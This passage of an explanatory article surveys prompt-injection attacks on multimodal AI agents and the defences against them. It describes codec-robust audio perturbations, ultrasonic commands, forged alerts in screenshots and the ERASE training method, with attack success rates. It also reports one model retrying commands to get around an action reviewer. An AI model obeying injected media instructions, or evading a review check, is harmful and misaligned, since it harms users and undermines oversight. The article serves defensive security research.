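Forcing an attacker to make audible noise helps if somebody is listening and can act in time. The owner of a voice assistant may hear a burst of harsh noise and cancel the assistant's next action. But people often ask an agent to summarise a podcast or meeting because they don't want to listen to it. Nobody is listening when an agent processes voicemail overnight, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the noise.

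Even a person who hears the noise may blame it on a bad connection. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a more ambitious goal for future work: forcing attackers to change the recording so much that people can hear the hidden words. They did not ask their listeners about words, so the study does not show how close Dompteur comes to this goal.

In some attacks, people hear the sound without understanding the command. *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022) generated a sound that speech recognisers transcribe as a command, then used a model of hearing to search for music that would mask it. The sound worked on commercial speech services 81.57% of the time by itself and 69.27% with the music. Most volunteers could not make out the command, even though they could adjust the volume. Dompteur's filter would delete only the parts that the music masks completely, and the remaining sound might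 still let a recogniser transcribe the command without letting a person understand it.

AudioHijack challenges Dompteur more directly. Chen and colleagues decided against masking because, they argue, Dompteur had shown that simple filtering easily removes masked perturbations. The echo they used instead is audible, as Dompteur requires, but Dompteur's protection depends on audible changes sounding wrong, and listeners have little reason to treat an echo as a warning.

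Ultrasonic commands get past the filter because the microphone shifts them to speech frequencies before the filter processes the recording. The filter estimates what a person would hear if the recording were played back, and the command would be audible then, even though people in the room could not hear it.

### Compression as a filter for audio-language models

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested a system that only transcribes speech. For audio-language models, researchers have tested a related defence, lossy compression, which also discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) found that EnCodec, a neural-network compression method, stopped almost all of its attacks. According to the paper, attackers who know about such a defence could design around it. In *AudioJailbreak* (2025), MP3 and AAC compression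 made jailbreaks less effective, but more than 20% still worked.

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, built an attack to survive compression. Their method, CodecAttack, converts the carrier into EnCodec's internal representation $z$ and perturbs that instead of the waveform:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(C_b(D(z+\delta))),\, y^*\big)$$

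$D$ turns the representation back into sound, $C_b$ compresses it with the Opus codec at a randomly chosen bitrate $b$, and $f$ is the audio-language model. Gradients cannot pass through Opus, so the attack runs the compression but computes the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. An attacker could try the same approach on Dompteur's filter to get gradients for the components the filter deletes.

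CodecAttack's goals included making a banking agent give an unauthorised response and making an interview-screening agent recommend a candidate. Across three scenarios and three models, it produced the target text in 85.5% of trials on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. A waveform attack trained against compression in the same way never exceeded 26%. CodecAttack also worked up to 100% of the time after MP3 compression and 84% after AAC, although its optimisation used neither format.

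Roh and colleagues found 88.4% of the perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, where compression preserves the most detail. This fits the prediction by Schönherr and colleagues that compression would move the weakness into the perceptible range. But people might still not notice a perturbation that survives compression, because compression also keeps some sound they cannot hear. The limit $\epsilon$ does not determine whether a perturbation is audible, since it applies to EnCodec's internal values and not to loudness.

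An experiment on the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio shows why a defence needs adaptive tests. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) deleted one frequency band at a time from finished jailbreak perturbations. Deleting the highest band lowered the success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%. But when they optimised new perturbations restricted to a random half of the spectrum, an average of 86% succeeded in a pilot with 20 prompts. Perturbations confined to one or two bands succeeded at most 40% of the time. Removing part of the spectrum can therefore break an existing attack without protecting the model from a new one, unless very little of the spectrum remains.

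### A visual counterpart

Eisenhofer and colleagues compare their approach with JPEG compression, which other researchers have used to remove adversarial noise from images. They note that such methods clean the input but do not retrain the model to rely on what remains.

A closer visual counterpart would adjust the earlier filter that simulates low vision to match the user's eyesight and screen, and retrain the model on the filtered images. In the earlier example of grey text on white, the filter would delete the 20-pixel letters, which are too small to read on the screen, and keep the large ones. But people can zoom in. Someone may upload a photograph of a contract because the print is too small to read, and a filter set for the current view would delete the text they need.

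Foveated input, which is sharp only near one point, would imitate how the eye loses detail away from the centre of gaze. It would match what the user sees only if the system knew where the user was looking, and people can look at any part of the picture. Neither kind of filter would remove a malicious image patch with visible noise, so the user would still have to be watching the screen and recognise the noise as a sign of tampering.

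## Training agents to ignore instructions found in media

Dompteur protects an agent only if somebody is listening. Another approach is to train the agent not to obey a stranger's instructions in a picture or recording, whether or not people can perceive them. The recruiter's agent, for example, should no more obey a sentence in large red letters than one hidden in faint noise.

The best argument for this view is that agents often work with nobody watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser and handle recurring work through email, text messages and Slack. Users have little reason to look at most of the pages and attachments such an agent opens, so an attacker may not need to hide the instructions. Visible instructions can also work better than hidden ones, as the earlier tests of plain and faint text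 on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 showed.

### Visible text diverts models too

In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) made images containing only a short task in clear, high-contrast print. The user asked the model only to transcribe the text. A reply passed if its edit distance from the text (the share of characters that would have to change) was below 0.1. When the printed task was to classify a restaurant review, the small open models Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both answered that the review was negative instead of copying the text.

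Adding these items to a larger test of instruction-following lowered InternVL3.5-8B's average score from 70.5% to 64.6%, but raised MiniCPM-V 4.5's from 73.4% to 76.8%. These averages cover the whole test, so they don't show how often a model did the printed task. A model could also fail an item by transcribing a short text perfectly but adding an introductory phrase. The examples still show that undisguised text can divert a model, even when the text doesn't tell the model to disregard the user.

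Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,547 examples of following instructions, which raised its score from 78.7% to 89.3%. Training without the transcription examples still raised the score to 88.4%, so most of the improvement came from general practice at following instructions.

### Forged alerts in an agent's screenshots

Obeying the wrong text matters more when the model controls a computer. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,083 attacked tasks in web browsing, desktop and phone control, document reading and video. They added forged system alerts to screenshots and video frames, and false official directives to receipts and CVs. For tasks on a screen, an attack succeeded if the model chose to click inside the forged button. For documents and video, it succeeded if the model's output did what the attacker wanted, such as returning a link.

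The original prompts made the attacks easier because the desktop prompt instructed the agent to trust on-screen messages and the document prompt instructed it to comply with administrative notices. Cui and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that replaced these instructions with one not to prioritize such messages over the user's task. They also tested the original prompts with an added rule requiring the agent to refuse malicious or illegal activity. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five kinds of task.

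| Model | Original prompts | Neutral prompts | Original prompts with safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.8% | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.9% | 36.0% | 8.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 73.6% | 65.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 27.1% | 35.2% | 8.6% |
| Average of all nine models | 55.2% | 50.6% | 19.5% |

The neutral prompts give the fairest estimate, and under them attacks still succeeded about half the time. Llama's low attack success rate under the original prompts doesn't show that it is safe, because it was also the weakest agent. Without an attack, it completed 69% of tasks, compared with an average of 84%.

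Click rates can understate how often the attack affects an agent. On desktop tasks with the original prompts, Claude clicked the forged button 42.6% of the time, but the attack either succeeded or disrupted the task in 79.0% of cases. In one trial, a model wrote that it would press the forged button, but its click missed. Successful clicks had no effect on a real computer, so the rates do not measure damage. The models are about a year old, and developers report much lower rates for newer ones.

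### Learning from a copy with the instruction erased

A safety rule in the prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, instead trained models to answer as if the injected instruction were absent. Their method, ERASE, assumes an attacker who can write into the media but cannot see the user's request or change the model or its prompt. The attacker puts the instruction in one continuous region and leaves the rest alone:

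- In an image, the region is a strip of black text on white, added above or below the picture.
- In a video, it is an inserted clip of white text on black.
- In a recording, it is an inserted passage of synthetic speech.

ERASE uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has better information. The copy, called the teacher, stays fixed while the student learns:

1. Software replaces the injected region with white space, black frames or silence. The media keep their original size or length.
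2. The student receives the attacked version with the user's request and writes an answer.
3. At each position in that answer, the teacher receives the erased version, the same request and the student's answer so far. It assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If $x$ is the attacked input, $\bar{x}$ the erased one and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, the loss at position $t$ is

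$$\ell_t(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid \bar{x}, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the user asks whether a dog barks in a recording, and the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no". The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If the inserted voice lowers the student's probability to 0.1, the loss is 1.76. After training raises it to 0.8, the loss is 0.04. If the injection does not change the probabilities, the loss starts at zero, so training on that example does not directly change the student.

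Hong and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the original recording, which is shorter than the attacked one because it lacks the inserted speech. Accuracy under attack was similar, but the student's word error rate on ordinary speech transcription was 22.1%, compared with 8.8% when the teacher used the erased recording.

After training, the student works alone and nobody has to locate the injected region.

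### Results on attacks and ordinary tasks

Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, with a separate version for each medium. The attacks used in training contained everyday requests, while those in the main test instructed the model to output a random string. The table gives results for the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters. "Correct" means the model answered the user's question, and "obeyed" means it followed the injected instruction at least partly.

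| Defence | Audio: correct | Audio: obeyed | Image: correct | Image: obeyed | Video: correct | Video: obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 18.4% | 42.6% | 4.8% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Added noise | 33.7% | 0% | 37.1% | 0% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
| ARGUS | 33.1% | 0.1% | 49.8% | 0% | 36.8% | 0.8% |
| SecOPD | 58.5% | 0% | 51.7% | 0% | 36.6% | 0% |
| ERASE | 60.1% | 0% | 54.1% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
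| None, without an attack | 60.6% | – | 51.7% | – | 38.0% | – |

While the model runs, ARGUS steers its internal activations and filters its output. SecOPD, a similar form of distillation designed for text injections, did nearly as well as ERASE here and slightly better on audio with the larger model, so erasing the region in place is only a modest improvement.

Blocking the attacker's output is not enough, as the audio results show. Without a defence, the inserted speech reduced correct answers by about 35 percentage points, although the model obeyed it only 18.4% of the time. ARGUS stopped the model from obeying the speech but recovered few of the correct answers. To measure the remaining influence, Hong and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with and without the injected region, averaging the KL divergence in both directions. For audio, the average was 6.26 without a defence,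 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE.

The image test was less demanding, because the undefended model obeyed in only 4.8% of trials. A second test used 75 new, more varied instructions, such as changing the language of the reply or adding an advertisement. The larger model obeyed these 59.2% of the time in audio without ERASE and 0.2% with it. With ERASE, the highest rate for either model in any medium was 0.4%. This test reused the earlier pictures, recordings and videos, so it shows that ERASE generalises to new instructions but does not test whether it works on new media files.

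ERASE had little effect on ordinary abilities. The smaller model's average on six tests of reasoning and perception fell from 58.5% to between 57.8% and 58.2%, depending on the training medium. Its word error rate in speech transcription rose from 7.9% to between 8.2% and 8.9%. ARGUS did far worse on these tests, largely because its filter rejected harmless answers. In the audio version, the filter rejected 96.0% of answers to a set of school mathematics problems.

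### Optimised perturbations remain untested

The threat model in *Erase the Injected Region* assumes that the attack doesn't make the media seem abnormal to the user, but the test attacks hardly fit that assumption. Anyone would notice a black screen of text in the middle of a video. This doesn't affect the argument that visibility is irrelevant, but it limits what the results show about hidden attacks.

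Every test attack contained words that the model could recognise as an instruction. A model that has learned to disregard written and spoken commands may still respond to a malicious image patch or an AudioHijack recording, neither of which contains such words.

Hong and colleagues also prepared each injection without regard to the defence, and they acknowledge that they did not evaluate adaptive attacks. An attacker with the trained student's parameters could run projected gradient descent directly against the student. The score of 0.0095 was measured on strips of text and inserted speech, so it is weak evidence of how the student would handle the worst perturbation such a search could find.

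Erasing the region is also harder when the perturbation covers content the user needs. For example, blanking a malicious patch in a photograph would remove part of the photograph. For these attacks, the teacher could instead be given the unaltered carrier, since it usually has the same size or length as the altered version. The robust CLIP encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues uses a similar idea, but training it involves searching for a damaging perturbation each time.

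Adding that search to ERASE would require a lot of computation, because AudioHijack recordings and universal image patches take a long time to optimise. Shorter searches would make training practical but might leave the model vulnerable to an attacker who searches for longer.

### What developers report

OpenAI trains its models to resist attacks that another AI system, GPT-Red, finds. In GPT-Red's tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may overstate the models' resistance, because GPT-Red also supplied attacks for training.

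The security firm Gray Swan offers an outside test that counts an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. The table adds results for Anthropic's Claude models, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for Opus 5.

| Model and release | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent using a graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
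| | Same agent, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| | Same agent, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The Gray Swan results for Claude and GPT may come from different sets of attacks, so they do not show which model is safer. Newer models from the same company are not always better either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for quietly reporting, under a reassuring headline, that Mythos 5 had become worse at blocking injections.

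The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. Some scenarios seem much more vulnerable than others, because if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would need only about eight attempts to reach 78.6%. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but if those scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

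None of these figures separately measures attacks that hide instructions in images or audio. OpenAI's Gray Swan results combine coding, tool use and computer use. Its tests of dots included 16,600 malicious emails, none of which succeeded, but an email is very different from an optimised recording.

### Checking actions without seeing the media

A separate check can stop some harmful actions even after an attack has taken over the model. The checker receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the picture or recording, so a perturbation in the recruiter's photograph can't affect it directly. The checker only has to judge whether sorting applications and drafting replies requires sending other candidates' files to an outside address.

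The attacker may still influence the checker through what the agent writes. A hijacked agent could write a persuasive explanation for its action or include an instruction aimed at the checker in the email it proposes to send. Giving the checker only plain facts, such as the tool, recipient and files involved, makes this harder.

A checker that doesn't see the media can't verify what the agent takes from them. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in a photograph, the checker can't determine whether the account number came from the invoice or from an attacker. Blocking every such payment would prevent the agent from doing the task. The checker would also miss an attack in which an applicant's photograph makes a recruiter's agent rank that applicant first, because the recruiter asked for a ranking.

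OpenAI uses a related check called Auto-review, in which a second model judges commands that would run outside a restricted environment. The description of Auto-review doesn't specify whether the reviewer sees the agent's media. If it does, a perturbation might affect both models. In tests on deliberately difficult cases, the reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action.

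The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review in 5% of trials, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to.

### Asking the user first

Requiring the user's confirmation before payments, messages or deletions, much as Trail of Bits recommends, can stop an attack however it is hidden. OpenAI tested a policy that tells its models when to pause for approval, using workplace tasks with unclear instructions and permissions. The tests measured all unintended outcomes, not just those caused by injections.

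| Model and outcome | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: all unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra: all unintended outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra: unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra: data sent where it should not go | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly improved the older model but made little difference to the newer one. It is also only an instruction to the model, so a perturbation that controls the model's output could make it skip asking for confirmation. Software outside the model can enforce confirmation more reliably. That software should show the actual recipient and contents, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly.

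Asking the user for confirmation is least practical for agents that work unattended. An agent processing voicemail overnight must either wait until morning or act without approval. Frequent requests also train people to click "yes". If only one request in 1,000 came from an attacker, the user would get used to approving the other 999. Asking only about unusual or irreversible actions means fewer requests, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions those are.

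### Forms and road signs

An agent that ignored every instruction in an image could not do some ordinary tasks, such as completing a form that says to write dates in a particular order or listing the steps in a photographed manual. A driverless car has to obey a stop sign. Whether an agent follows an instruction therefore has to depend on what the user or operator has authorised, not simply on where the words appear.

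A user who asks an agent to complete a form authorises it to follow the directions for filling in each box, but not an instruction at the bottom to search their email. The neutral prompts in *MMA-SafetyBench* make a similar exception for on-screen messages that the user's task clearly requires.

ERASE has no such exception in its training, because the teacher never sees the injected text. A model trained this way could ignore text it needs, such as the instructions on a form or the printed instruction in *MM-IFEval-Pro*'s transcription task, which the model should copy without carrying out. The image-trained model could still read text, as its score on a general text-reading test fell only from 81.9% to 79.1%. Hong and colleagues did not test whether it would follow a legitimate instruction in an image.

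This rule misses some attacks because they fit the user's request too well. An agent that pays a forged invoice into a criminal's account is making the kind of payment the user wants made, and a car that obeys a false road sign is doing something cars normally do. In these cases the agent needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the supplier's account number in earlier records or a map showing the road layout.
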